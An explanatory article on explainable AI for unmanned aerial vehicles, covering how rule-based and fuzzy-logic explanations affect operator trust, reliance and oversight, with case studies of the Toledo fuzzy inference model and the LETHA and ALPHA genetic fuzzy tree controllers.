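# Explainable AI for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles: Rule-Based Explanations and Operator Trust

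## What an operator needs to know about a drone's decisions

Explainable AI is a branch of AI research that tries to make a computer system's output understandable to the people who use it or have to answer for it. In work on drones (unmanned aerial vehicles of any size), that output is usually a movement, such as a turn or a descent, or an alert. The operator most often needs the explanation. Operators supervise one or more drones and can intervene, whether or not they steer by hand. One way to explain a drone's decision is to state it as an if-then rule. Some drones run on such rules, while for others researchers work the rules out from the drone's behaviour.

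Suppose a drone is searching a hillside for a missing walker, flying at 60 metres and 10 metres a second with its camera pointing at the ground. Mist drifts across the slope, and the drone descends to 30 metres and slows to 4 metres a second without being told to. The operator sees the height and speed readings fall. The descent may be sensible, since the camera may get a clear view of the ground again from lower down, but a weak battery or a faulty height sensor could produce the same readings.

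The operator may first ask what the drone is doing. If the answer is that it is descending on purpose to keep searching, they can stop suspecting a fault and tell the team on foot where the drone will be. If they also ask why, they get a reason they can check against what they know. For example, the drone may be descending because visibility has dropped below the distance at which its camera can make out a person. The operator may know that the mist is forecast to lift in five minutes, or that a power line crosses the slope at 35 metres.

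Operators may also ask why the drone did not do something else, such as climb above the mist or turn back. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) point out that people who ask "why this?" often have a particular alternative in mind, so a contrastive answer ("why this and not that") can be short. Such an answer lets the operator redirect the drone instead of just cancelling its plan. Finally, operators may ask what the drone will do next. An operator who knows that it will climb again once visibility recovers knows when to look back at the screen.

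These questions overlap with what human-factors researchers call situational awareness. *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* quotes Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is around, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen shortly. Researchers can measure situational awareness by freezing a scenario partway through and questioning the person watching. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* used this method with 100 people and replays of drives in Las Vegas.

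People can predict what a system will do without knowing why it does it, and they can know why without predicting well. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people saw explanations of an AI's outputs, then predicted further outputs and tried to state its decision rule. Among those who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted with at least 80% accuracy, but only 12 of the 23 could state the rule. In a group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but 9 of them predicted with less than 80% accuracy. An operator who can anticipate the search drone's next move may therefore still be wrong about the reason for it, and that error will matter when the reason no longer applies.

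Test pilots of military drones already have to judge whether a surprising decision is sound. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), a commentary for War on the Rocks, describes flight tests of collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants as wingmen for its fighter pilots. On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, it had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a mapped area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a pre-planned heading to lower the risk of a mid-air collision. Test pilots instinctively stop whenever a machine does something surprising, and Search objects that this discards good surprises along with bad ones. The Air Force has no guidance that teaches operators to judge "whether a surprising agent is smart or broken".

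### Approving an action and supervising one

How much an explanation can help depends on when the operator can act on it. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it, so the search drone would hover at the edge of the mist until the operator approved its descent. Under management by exception, the software acts unless the human vetoes the action, so the drone would already be descending. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) uses "human-on-the-loop" for robots that need no explicit human control, though people still watch them and occasionally intervene.

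An operator may have very little time to use the veto. At a descent rate of 3 metres a second, the search drone loses its 30 metres in ten seconds, during which the operator has to notice the change, read the reason, weigh it and press something. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto a computer solution during the Iraq war. The system, working by exception, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators' displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in a very complex system. An explanation on such a display would have had to be correct as well as quick to read.

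Some evidence supports requiring an operator's consent before a drone acts. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues that Cummings and colleagues review, operators of up to four drones performed best, had the best awareness of the situation and reported the most trust when they approved actions in advance. But each approval adds to the operator's work, and approvals accumulate with more drones or a faster mission. Other work in the same review found that management by exception improved performance in scheduling and carrying out high-level tasks. Operators may also approve a request without considering it. In one experiment with simulated combat drones, operators had got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and the rate of attacks on non-targets rose under the higher levels of automation.

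Operators still need to understand a drone when it does more of the work itself. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* used simulation to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. When the model included the delays that people introduce (getting their bearings again, dealing with several drones in a queue, losing track of the situation), the estimates fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situational awareness. Even for a highly automated system in which the operator intervenes only by exception, lost awareness alone cut the estimate by 36%.

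### Three sources for the same rule

A rule-based explanation explains a decision with an if-then rule that links conditions to an action or a cause. For the search drone, a rule might be "if visibility is below 50 metres and a search is under way, then descend and slow". A rule can also infer a cause from evidence, as in "if height and speed both fall while the battery is healthy, then the cause is mist". Quite different systems can produce the same explanation, and the operator cannot tell from the wording which kind produced it.

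An explanation may be a rule from the drone's own controller. For example, if the drone descends because the visibility reading meets a rule's condition, the explanation displays that rule. This accurately describes the decision as long as the display shows the rule that the software executed. The decision can still be wrong, because the rule may be bad or the reading inaccurate. And if a dozen rules each contribute a little to the final speed, showing one of them leaves out most of the decision.

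Alternatively, the controller may be a model that people can't read, such as a neural network, and the rule may come from a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates it. Engineers record what the network did in many situations, then fit the surrogate to that record. Because the rule on the screen comes from the surrogate, its value depends on fidelity, meaning how often the surrogate agrees with the real controller. High average fidelity can hide errors in rare conditions. If mist makes up 2% of the recorded flying time, a surrogate could agree with the network 98% of the time and disagree with it whenever there is mist.

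Errors of this kind affect what people learn. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 14 people could state the AI's real decision rule after fully correct explanations, 17 after explanations that were 85% correct, 4 at 70%, and 2 at 55%. Those explanations highlighted parts of the data instead of giving if-then rules, so the exact figures may not apply to a drone's surrogate. They suggest that people can still learn the rule despite a few errors, but mostly fail to once correctness drops below some point between 85% and 70%.

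A rule can also come from an agent's goals. Some drone software stores an explicit goal (find the walker), "beliefs", which are recorded statements about the world (visibility is 40 metres), and plans for particular combinations of goals and beliefs. An explanation generator can turn these into a rule, such as "if the goal is to keep the ground in view and the software has recorded mist, then descend". Such a rule resembles the way people explain one another's actions and, unlike a bare threshold, includes a purpose. It describes the system accurately if the software actually chooses its actions from those goals and beliefs. However, it gives little information about where a belief came from, so if an image classifier mistook smoke for mist, the explanation will cite mist.

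Two other forms of explanation are common. Feature attribution scores how much each input mattered (visibility 0.7, wind 0.2, battery 0.1), so the operator learns which input mattered most but not the value at which the decision would change. A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, if visibility had been 200 metres, the drone would have held its height.

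These forms overlap. The contrastive rules that van der Waa and colleagues tested are also counterfactuals, because they give both the condition for the actual advice and the condition for the alternative. No single form is easiest to understand in every case. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict an AI's classifications and work out how to change them, using rules, weights (a form of feature attribution) or both. Weights helped most with grading wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects. Rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. People also found rules harder to recall than to read, and predicted less accurately from memory. An operator with no time to reread a decision tree is in much the same position, although the study's participants were classifying rows of a table rather than operating aircraft.

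### Trust and reliance

Designers of explanations often hope to raise the operator's trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, namely what the operator does with the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may distrust the search drone's descent but let it continue because two other drones need attention. An operator may also trust the drone completely but fly it by hand because they are confident in their own flying.

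Lee and See also distinguish two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when its performance doesn't justify it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it can be specific to one function. An operator may be right to trust the search drone much more to hold its height than to tell a walker from a sheep.

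Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. (The related idea of appropriate trust has no single definition, according to a research review by Jonker, Tielman and colleagues.) The descent into the mist has four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **Descent is right** | The camera sees the ground and the search goes on | The drone climbs back into the mist and a strip of hillside goes unsearched |
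| **Descent is wrong** | The drone flies down towards a power line | The operator stops the drone in time |

Higher trust alone moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Suppose that 90 of 100 descents are right and 10 are wrong, and that the operator follows 80% of them without being able to tell which is which. The operator needlessly overrules 18 good descents and catches 2 bad ones. If a reassuring explanation then leads the operator to follow every descent, the 18 needless interventions disappear, but so do the 2 catches. The number of correct choices rises from 74 to 90, but all ten bad descents go ahead instead of eight. This is an improvement only if a bad descent does less than nine times the harm of a needless intervention, which is hardly true of a collision. Any measure of appropriate reliance therefore has to count the two rows separately.

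Explanations can have this reassuring effect. van der Waa and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had diabetes and gave them computer advice on insulin doses, in some cases with a rule-based explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but they also seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was incorrect. Overall, people's decisions were no better than with no explanation. The researchers had expected the rules not to be persuasive, because a rule is factual and gives little reason to believe that the advice is correct. Nothing about the mechanism looks specific to medicine, although choosing insulin doses is very different from operating drones.

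Automation bias is the error of accepting a machine's output and ignoring evidence against it. It belongs in the lower left cell of the table. Cummings and colleagues see it in the Patriot shootdowns and consider it more likely under management by exception, where doing nothing counts as agreement.

### Before, during and after the flight

Engineers have more time to read an explanation than an operator does in flight, and they can use it to find faults before the drone takes off. An engineer who reads "if visibility is below 50 metres, then descend and slow" may notice that the rule doesn't check for obstacles below, such as power lines, and can fix it. Operators can also rehearse before a flight. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, told a roundtable in July 2026 that simulation was the best way for operators to learn to use the new combat aircraft, because they can run far more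 trials that way. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". Rehearsal gives an operator a record of when the drone was right, which a rule shown in flight cannot provide on its own.

During the flight, the explanation has to help the operator make a decision, often within seconds. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that when the German Aerospace Center studied AI assistance for airline crews, pilots wanted to know why the system recommended an action and what its limitations were. For the search drone, the explanation might add to the mist rule that the map does not show power lines. But each addition takes time to read, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang warn that rich explanations tend to overload people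 who are watching several drones and can reduce their understanding of the situation.

After an accident, investigators have time again but need a different kind of detail. European aviation guidance similarly distinguishes information for engineers and investigators from information for the user in flight. If the search drone hit the power line on its way down, investigators would want the visibility figure the software held at that second, the rule that acted on it, and what was on the operator's screen. A rule-based controller can log the first two exactly. A surrogate can give only a likely account of what the neural network did, and an investigator who mistakes that account for a record may correct a rule the drone never used.

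## Inferring why a drone left its path: the Toledo fuzzy model

Investigators who have no log of the controller's decisions have to work backwards from what the drone did. *Evolving Rule-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Keneni, Kaur et al., 2019) describes a model that does this for a simulated drone. Researchers at the University of Toledo in Ohio and Soar Technology (SoarTech), a company that develops software for the US military, built the model. The drone follows a planned route but sometimes leaves it because of the weather or an enemy. The model uses the flight record to estimate the weather and the enemy's distance, which gives the operator a likely reason for the detour.

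The drone's controller and the model that explains it are both fuzzy inference systems. Such systems calculate a number from fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. The two systems' rules have different forms of conclusion, which affects how much an operator can learn from reading them.

### How fuzzy rules produce a number

An ordinary rule such as "if the enemy is within 5 km, then turn away" makes the drone turn at 4.9 km and fly on at 5.1 km, although a sensor might not be able to tell the two distances apart. A fuzzy rule replaces the limit with a word such as "near", and a membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a distance counts as near. For example, if the degree is 1 up to 2 km and falls in a straight line to 0 at 12 km, an enemy at 4 km is near to degree 0.8. If "far" rises as "near" falls, the same enemy is far to degree 0.2.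 The system treats the distance as known, so 0.8 measures how well "near" describes 4 km, not the probability that the enemy is near.

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*, use membership functions to turn a drone towards a ground vehicle. An object detector draws a box around the vehicle in the camera image, and the fuzzy system describes the box in words. Its horizontal position can be left, centre or right, its size can be far, mid or near (a bigger box means a closer vehicle), and its shape can be wide, normal or tall. In one version of the system, positions run on a scale from 0 to 1, and a position of 0.1 is "left" to degree 0.8. The designers set the ends of the scale from the recorded flights, after cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of values. The meaning of "left" or "near" therefore depends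 on the data they collected, and an operator who reads "near" on a screen may have a different distance in mind.

Most rules have more than one condition, and the system combines the degrees to which they are met into a single strength for the rule. Designers usually take either the smallest degree or the product. If the enemy is near to degree 0.8 and the weather is clear to degree 0.5, a rule that requires both has a strength of 0.5 using the smallest degree and 0.4 using the product. Several rules normally apply at once with different strengths, so the system has to merge their conclusions.

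In a Mamdani system, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, each conclusion is also a fuzzy word. Suppose the rules are "if the enemy is near, then turn sharply" and "if the enemy is far, then turn slightly". A sharp turn covers 50 to 70 degrees and fits best at 60, while a slight turn covers 0 to 20 degrees and fits best at 10. With the enemy at 4 km, the rules have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. The system draws each conclusion as a triangle, cuts it off at the height of the rule's strength, and finds the centre of the combined area, which gives a turn of 46 degrees. An operator can read both rules without knowing this arithmetic.

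A Sugeno system (also called Takagi–Sugeno) has the same kind of conditions, but each rule concludes with a number or a formula. The output is the average of these conclusions, weighted by the strengths of the rules:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the strength of rule $i$ and $f_i$ is the value its formula gives. If one rule has a strength of 0.8 and gives an enemy distance of 2 km, and another has a strength of 0.2 and gives 10 km, the output is (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 3.6 km. Because the weighted average divides by the total strength, only the ratio between the strengths matters, so strengths of 0.4 and 0.1 would also give 3.6 km.

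Neither rule on its own gave 3.6 km. The operator would see 2 km if the screen showed only the stronger rule, and would not know that the rules differed by 8 km if it showed only the output.

Engineers accept the less readable conclusions because they are more precise. A Mamdani system can only blend the output words it has, so in the example above it could never command a turn of more than 60 degrees, the centre of "sharply". Ahmari and colleagues cite this saturation and coarse output as weaknesses of Mamdani systems in estimating continuous quantities. They built both types with the same 27 conditions, covering every combination of the three words for each of the three descriptions of the box, and kept the Mamdani version as the readable baseline.

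Their Sugeno version estimated the turn with an average error of 0.14 degrees, and its estimates were almost always within a degree of the correct value. They worked from 6,169 camera frames and took the correct values from a motion-capture system. But the direction of the estimated turn matched the side of the image the vehicle was on in only about 90% of cases. Some of the mismatches may have come from vehicles close to the middle, where a tiny change reverses the direction. Even so, someone who had learned "if the target is left, turn left" would have been wrong about the direction of the system's estimate about one time in ten.

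### Three missions and a model that runs in reverse

Keneni and colleagues used each type of system for a different job. In the first phase, Mamdani rules steered the drone past weather and enemies on three simulated missions. These rules go from circumstances to an action. For example, a rule might make the drone steer away if the weather is bad. The missions produced a record of the drone's actions, and because the whole world was simulated, the researchers could also know the weather and the enemy's location at the time.

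In the second phase, they built a Sugeno model that does the reverse, estimating the drone's circumstances from its actions.

| | Controller (first phase) | Explanation model (second phase) |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of rule** | Mamdani, with conclusions in words | Sugeno, with conclusions as formulas |
| **What goes in** | Weather and enemies | Time, two coordinates, heading, attack, continue, steer |
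| **What comes out** | The drone's action | Weather and enemy distance |

Four of the seven inputs to the second model give the time and the drone's position and heading. The other three describe whether it was attacking, continuing or steering. Someone with only a radar track of the flight would have to work out this action before using the model.

The second phase is much easier in simulation than with a real drone. To fit a model that estimates enemy distance, researchers need examples in which they already know the distance. In a simulator, they can look it up. After a real flight, they might never find out whether there was an enemy behind the ridge, so they would have few such examples.

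### Finding six rules in the flight record

Writing the reverse rules by hand would be impractical. Three words for each of seven inputs, as in the ground-vehicle system, would give 2,187 (3^7) combinations of conditions, most of which would never occur in flight. Keneni and colleagues instead used subtractive clustering, which groups similar moments in the data, and made one rule for each group.

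The method treats every recorded moment as a point and gives each point a score for how many others lie close to it:

$$P_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{4\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{r_a^2}\right)$$

Here, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two of the $n$ points, the double bars mean the distance between them, and $r_a$ is a radius that the designer chooses. A neighbour in almost the same place adds nearly 1 to the score, while one at a distance of $r_a$ adds about 0.02. The designer normally rescales the inputs first, because otherwise a heading in degrees would count for far more than a position in kilometres.

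The point with the highest score, $P_1^*$, becomes the first centre, $x_1^*$. The method then subtracts from every point an amount that depends on how close it is to that centre, which is where the name comes from:

$$P_i \leftarrow P_i - P_1^* \exp\left(-\frac{4\,\lVert x_i - x_1^* \rVert^2}{r_b^2}\right)$$

Designers usually make the second radius, $r_b$, somewhat larger than the first, so that the next centre isn't right beside the one already chosen. The point with the highest remaining score becomes the second centre, and the process repeats until the highest remaining score is a small fraction of the first centre's score.

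For example, four points on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, with $r_a$ at 0.5 and $r_b$ at 0.75, have scores of 2.38, 2.70, 2.38 and 1.00. The point at 0.1 has the highest score, so it becomes the first centre. After the subtraction, its two neighbours have scores below zero, but the point at 1.0 still has 0.99 and becomes the second centre. The four points therefore produce two rules, one for inputs close to 0.1 and one for inputs close to 1.0.

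The number of rules therefore depends partly on the designer's settings. A smaller radius produces more groups, and so more rules, from the same data. The stopping point also matters, because it can exclude rare events. Suppose the busiest group in a flight record has a score of 200 and the method stops at 15% of that, or 30. An unusual evasive manoeuvre that takes up only ten recorded moments can score at most about 10, so it gets no rule of its own. The model will then use rules derived from more ordinary flying to explain what may be the manoeuvre the operator most wants to understand.

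Clustering gives a rough first version of the rules, which Keneni and colleagues then tuned with an adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system (ANFIS). ANFIS arranges the fuzzy calculation as a network whose layers calculate, in order, the membership degrees, the rule strengths, each rule's weighted conclusion and the total. Training adjusts the system to reduce the difference between the total and the correct answer. In the usual procedure, each round first holds the membership functions fixed and finds the best coefficients for the rules' formulas by least squares, then holds the formulas fixed and adjusts the membership functions slightly.

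ANFIS still produces a set of rules, although its training resembles that of a neural network. Because the training rewards only accuracy, it can stretch or move a membership function until the function no longer matches any word a person would use for it, and nothing in the procedure corrects this.

The final model has six rules, and Keneni and colleagues report an error below 0.05. They also tested it on noisy data.

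### How much a low error proves

An error of 0.05 would be 50 metres if distance is measured in kilometres, but 500 metres on a scale where 1 stands for 10 km. An error of 50 metres hardly matters to an operator who wants to know whether an enemy was near. As with a surrogate's average fidelity, a figure for the whole flight can hide larger errors in the few moments when the drone leaves its route, so a separate figure for those moments would be more informative.

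The model could also score well without learning anything about the drone's behaviour. Its inputs include the time and the drone's coordinates, so if an enemy stayed in one place throughout a mission, the model could learn that location and calculate the distance from the drone's position alone. On a new mission with the enemy somewhere else, it would still predict an enemy at the old location, and the explanation would look just as precise.

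Researchers can test for this by fitting the model to two missions and trying it on the third. Setting aside random moments from all three missions is a weaker test, because the moments just before and after a hidden one are nearly identical to it. Researchers could also remove the heading and the three action inputs and see how much worse the estimates get. If the error barely changed, the estimates would depend on where the drone was rather than on what it did.

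The noise test is relevant because a drone in the field has imperfect readings of its position and heading. Random errors in these readings tend to average out over a few seconds, but averaging doesn't correct a compass that reads 20 degrees too high for the whole flight. Adding noise also leaves the missions unchanged, so a model that had memorised where the enemies were could tolerate a good deal of noise and still be wrong on the next mission.

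### Inferring a cause and reporting a reason

The Toledo model estimates the circumstances in which the drone turned, without using the controller's rules. If it estimates that the enemy was 2 km away, the operator still has to infer that the drone turned for that reason. That inference is often reasonable. But if the model reports both a near enemy and bad weather, the operator can't tell from those estimates which of them made the drone turn, or whether either would have been enough alone.

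The inference can also fail because different circumstances can lead to the same action. For example, a drone might reach the same point at the same time on two missions and make the same turn, once in clear weather with an enemy 2 km away and once in a storm with an enemy 10 km away. All seven inputs are identical, so the model has to give the same answer for both. Fitting by least squares makes that answer the average, an enemy 6 km away in middling weather, which matches neither mission. A low error suggests that such cases were uncommon on the three missions that Keneni and colleagues simulated, but it doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

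Other software handles this ambiguity by keeping several explanations open. *Towards an ASP-Based Architecture for Autonomous UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (2014) describes drones that share a mission plan and reason about it with logic rules. When a drone observes something that doesn't fit the plan, its software looks for unobserved events that would explain it. It may hypothesise, for example, that a teammate has malfunctioned and stopped following the plan. By default, it assumes that such a teammate stays at its last location. If that doesn't fit either, the software can suppose that the teammate began to behave unpredictably, and it then considers every course of action the teammate could have taken since. These inferences can also be wrong, but an operator would know from a list of candidate causes that there was something to check, and would not know this from a single figure such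 as 6 km.

The simulated drone's controller consisted of fuzzy rules, so logging which rules applied at each moment, and how strongly, would have explained its behavior better than inferring the cause afterward. Comparing that log with the inferred cause would also have been a stricter test than the error in enemy distance, because it would show how often the model attributed a turn to the weather when the enemy had caused it.

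An inferred cause is more useful when nobody can read the controller. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, suggests pairing a black-box model, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, with a fuzzy system that helps people understand it. The Toledo experiment is limited evidence that this would work, because fuzzy rules usually produce smooth behaviour that another fuzzy system can easily fit, whereas a neural network may behave in ways that six rules can't capture.

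A record of the controller's rules may also leave out information the operator needs. SoarTech described this problem when it announced EpEx (Episodic Memory Reconstruction for UAS Behavior Explanation), a project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory with the University of Toledo as a partner. According to the company, the main challenge is that the operator reviewing a mission has different information from what the drone had when it decided. Suppose the drone's radar showed a contact for three seconds and the drone turned away. An operator who reviews the flight an hour later sees an empty map and an apparently pointless detour. The rule "if the enemy is near, then turn" won't help much unless the operator also learns that the drone had briefly detected an enemy.

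The reverse model can supply that missing circumstance only if the drone's information was accurate. If the researchers fit the model to the true distances of enemies, it learns to estimate how far away enemies really were. When a false radar contact makes the drone turn, no true distance explains the turn. The cause was the drone's mistaken reading, and finding it requires a record of the sensor data.

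### What an operator could read in the rules

Six rules are easier to read than 2,187, but each one is long. A rule from subtractive clustering normally has a condition for every input, which makes seven here, and its conclusion is a formula. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves the heading and action terms out of the formula. If the time is around 40 seconds, the drone is around 3 km east and 5 km north, it is heading roughly west, and it is steering rather than attacking or continuing, then the enemy distance in kilometres is 1.2 + 0.01 × time + 0.3 × east − 0.1 × north.

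At those values, the formula gives 2 km. An operator could check the arithmetic but would learn little from it. The numbers come from fitting a small region of the data, and the 0.3 in front of "east" doesn't mean that enemies retreat as the drone flies east. A full linear formula for seven inputs needs eight numbers, one for each input and a constant. Six rules therefore need 48 numbers to estimate enemy distance and another 48 for the weather. The operator would also need to know the strength of each rule to see how the formulas combine.

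Ferdaus, Dam and colleagues (2024) also write, in *X-Fuzz*, that most existing fuzzy models that learn continuously from streaming data lack transparency because of the linear formulas in their Sugeno conclusions. The Toledo design uses such formulas in the part of the system that is supposed to explain, while the part that flies the drone has conclusions in words. The opposite arrangement would be more useful to an operator.

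One remedy is to turn the numbers back into words, using a membership function like the one described earlier. The estimate of 3.6 km could become "the enemy was probably near". *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) takes a similar approach to explaining how software classifies aircraft descents. Its rules use words such as low, medium and high for one feature of the flight, and few, moderate and many for another. For each value, the system keeps only the word that fits best. This makes the rules short but loses the gradual boundaries that were the reason for using fuzzy logic. For example, a value that is "medium" to degree 0.51 and "high" to degree 0.49 appears only as "medium".

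Keneni and colleagues evaluated their model by its prediction error and its response to noise, but did not test whether operators understood it. A low error shows that the estimates were close to the simulator's values, but it would take an experiment with people to find out whether operators could use them to tell a sensible detour from a fault. Such an experiment could show operators a series of detours, with and without the explanation, and ask them what caused each one and whether they would have intervened. It would need to include detours that the model explained incorrectly. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, volunteers tended to follow incorrect advice when it came with a rule, and operators might accept a mistaken "enemy at 2 km" just as readily.

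### Later uses of the idea

*Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* (2019), by other researchers, mentions a fuzzy-logic explanation for drones that matches the Toledo model, in which a visual platform displays if-then rules. The paper separates data-driven work, which interprets the opaque machine learning that analyses a drone's sensor data, from goal-driven work, which makes a drone's autonomous behaviour understandable. It classes the fuzzy model as goal-driven. This fits the subject of the model's explanations, which is why the drone left its route. But the model contains no explicit goals, and its six rules came from fitting data.

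SoarTech also sells explanation software under the EpEx name. According to its product page, the *EpEx engine* combines episodic memory (a store of past events) with causal reasoning, and its proven uses include mission debriefs for autonomous systems. SoarTech says the engine's causal models need little or no training data. That would avoid one weakness of the Toledo method, which needs many flights with known causes before it can explain a new one. SoarTech doesn't mention fuzzy rules in the product description.

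## Controllers made of rules: genetic fuzzy trees

When a drone's controller consists of readable rules, a screen can show the rules that applied, so nobody has to infer the reason for a turn from the flight record, as they must with the Toledo model. But hard problems need many rules. Air combat involves dozens of readings, too many for anyone to write or read a rule for every combination. A genetic fuzzy tree divides the decision among many small fuzzy systems, some of which use the outputs of others. A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection, chooses the rules.

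### LETHA's eight small systems

*Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced the method with LETHA (Learning Enhanced Tactical Handling Algorithm), a controller for a squadron of four simulated combat drones. The drones follow a fixed route to their targets while ground sites and enemy aircraft fire missiles at them. Each drone can defend itself with a laser that recharges slowly or with a limited supply of missiles, and LETHA chooses which weapon to fire and when. Some ground stations also jam the drones' radios, which stops the drones from coordinating.

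LETHA has eight fuzzy systems. Four of them run while the drones can communicate, and three of those four handle each attack. One uses the remaining mission time and the number of known threats to set how freely the drones use weapons, with an attitude of brave, normal or cowardly. Another selects the laser or a missile, and the third sets how long to wait before firing the laser. The fourth gives each drone one of four roles and updates the roles regularly. The other four systems, one for each role, take over when the enemy jams the radios.

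The researchers added the system for attitudes after they noticed that the squadron was being destroyed because it saved weapons it no longer needed. Even with a full supply of missiles, one threat left and the exit close by, it fired only one shot at an incoming missile. Each shot had a 90% chance of stopping its target, so a second would have cut the chance of the missile getting through from 10% to 1%. The researchers could inspect every existing rule, but inspecting those rules doesn't show that one is missing.

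### How a genetic algorithm chooses rules

Each small system works from a table of rules, which has nine rules if there are two inputs with three words each. Ernest and colleagues number the possible conclusions and write the nine rules' conclusions in a fixed order, so a string such as 012123133 records the whole table. Further digits adjust the membership functions. A 5 leaves the end of a function where it is, while lower and higher digits move it in opposite directions. LETHA's full string has 448 digits, 411 for rule conclusions and 37 for membership functions.

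The algorithm begins with random strings. It builds a controller from each string, flies it through six simulated training missions and scores it. To choose a parent, it picks several strings at random and takes the one with the highest score. It combines parts of two parents, occasionally changes a digit at random, and replaces the whole population with the offspring. LETHA's training ran for 80 generations and took about 30 hours on one laptop.

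A lucky run of hits sometimes raises a poor controller's score, so the researchers kept 44 strings that had scored close to the best and flew each through the missions another 40 times. The winner averaged 2,073 points. The highest score in any single training trial was 2,358, from a different generation than the winner's.

The scoring system determines which rules survive. A controller earned 2 points for firing the laser at an enemy missile and none for using a defensive missile. It earned 100 for completing the mission and lost 40 if the enemy destroyed a drone. A rule that favors the laser may exist because of those 2 points. An operator who reads the rule gets an accurate account of how the drone chose, but can't see the scoring behind the rule.

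The winning controller then flew 12 new missions 100 times each and succeeded in 91% to 100% of attempts, depending on the mission. The researchers had given the squadron enough missiles on each mission to make a 90% success rate achievable. The results are therefore good evidence that the rules carried over to new missions, but little evidence of how the squadron would perform with fewer missiles. The simulation was also simple, with two dimensions, perfect sensors and drones that could not dodge. Ernest and colleagues call such controllers easy for operators to understand, but didn't test this with operators.

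### Why the small systems form a tree

A single table for six inputs with five words each needs 5^6, or 15,625, rules. Five two-input systems in a cascade can handle the same inputs with 125 rules, 25 per system. The first system combines two inputs, and each later system combines the previous output with one more input. For LETHA, the researchers calculated that a single table would have required a string of about 660 trillion digits.

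The saving comes with a loss of information, because each system passes on only one number. Suppose the search drone's first system combines visibility and wind into "flying conditions". Thick mist on a calm day and strong gusts on a clear day might both give a score of 0.3. The drone should perhaps descend in mist and climb away from the slope in gusts, but the later systems receive 0.3 in both cases, so they can't distinguish mist from gusts. A single table with all six inputs could treat the two cases differently.

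Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, compared the two designs in StarCraft II, a computer strategy game. They controlled a tank's firing with a tree of three systems and 75 rules, then with a single table of 625 rules that used the same four inputs. After 50 generations of training, the single table scored slightly higher. A third version put every decision for all the units into one table of about four million rules, and it learned much worse. They trained each version only once, so the small difference between the first two may be chance. The third version's much worse result suggests that splitting up a big problem is worth some loss of detail.

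A tree can also become harder to understand during training. Designers may name an output "flying conditions", but the genetic algorithm selects only for a high score. It can change the system that produces this output until the output no longer measures flying conditions, as long as the rules that use the output change to match. The operator would still see "flying conditions are poor" on the screen.

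### ALPHA's air combat

In May 2015, Ernest's company, Psibernetix, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory began applying the method to air-to-air combat. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes the resulting controller, ALPHA. Its main purpose was to serve as an opponent for pilots in training, and it flew only in simulation.

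In the published mission, ALPHA controlled four red aircraft against two blue ones that started 54 nautical miles away. The blue side had longer-range missiles and the support of an aircraft whose radar covered the whole area. All the aircraft had the same flying performance, and they fought beyond visual range. ALPHA was not given the number of enemy aircraft, and its sensors were noisy and could fail.

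Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, took control of the blue side. He had taught enemy tactics and worked as an air battle manager, directing fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft. Lee easily defeated the laboratory's earlier software. In repeated attempts against the more mature version of ALPHA, he lost every time and never shot down a red aircraft. Ernest and Cohen do not give the number of attempts, and they left formal results to later publications.

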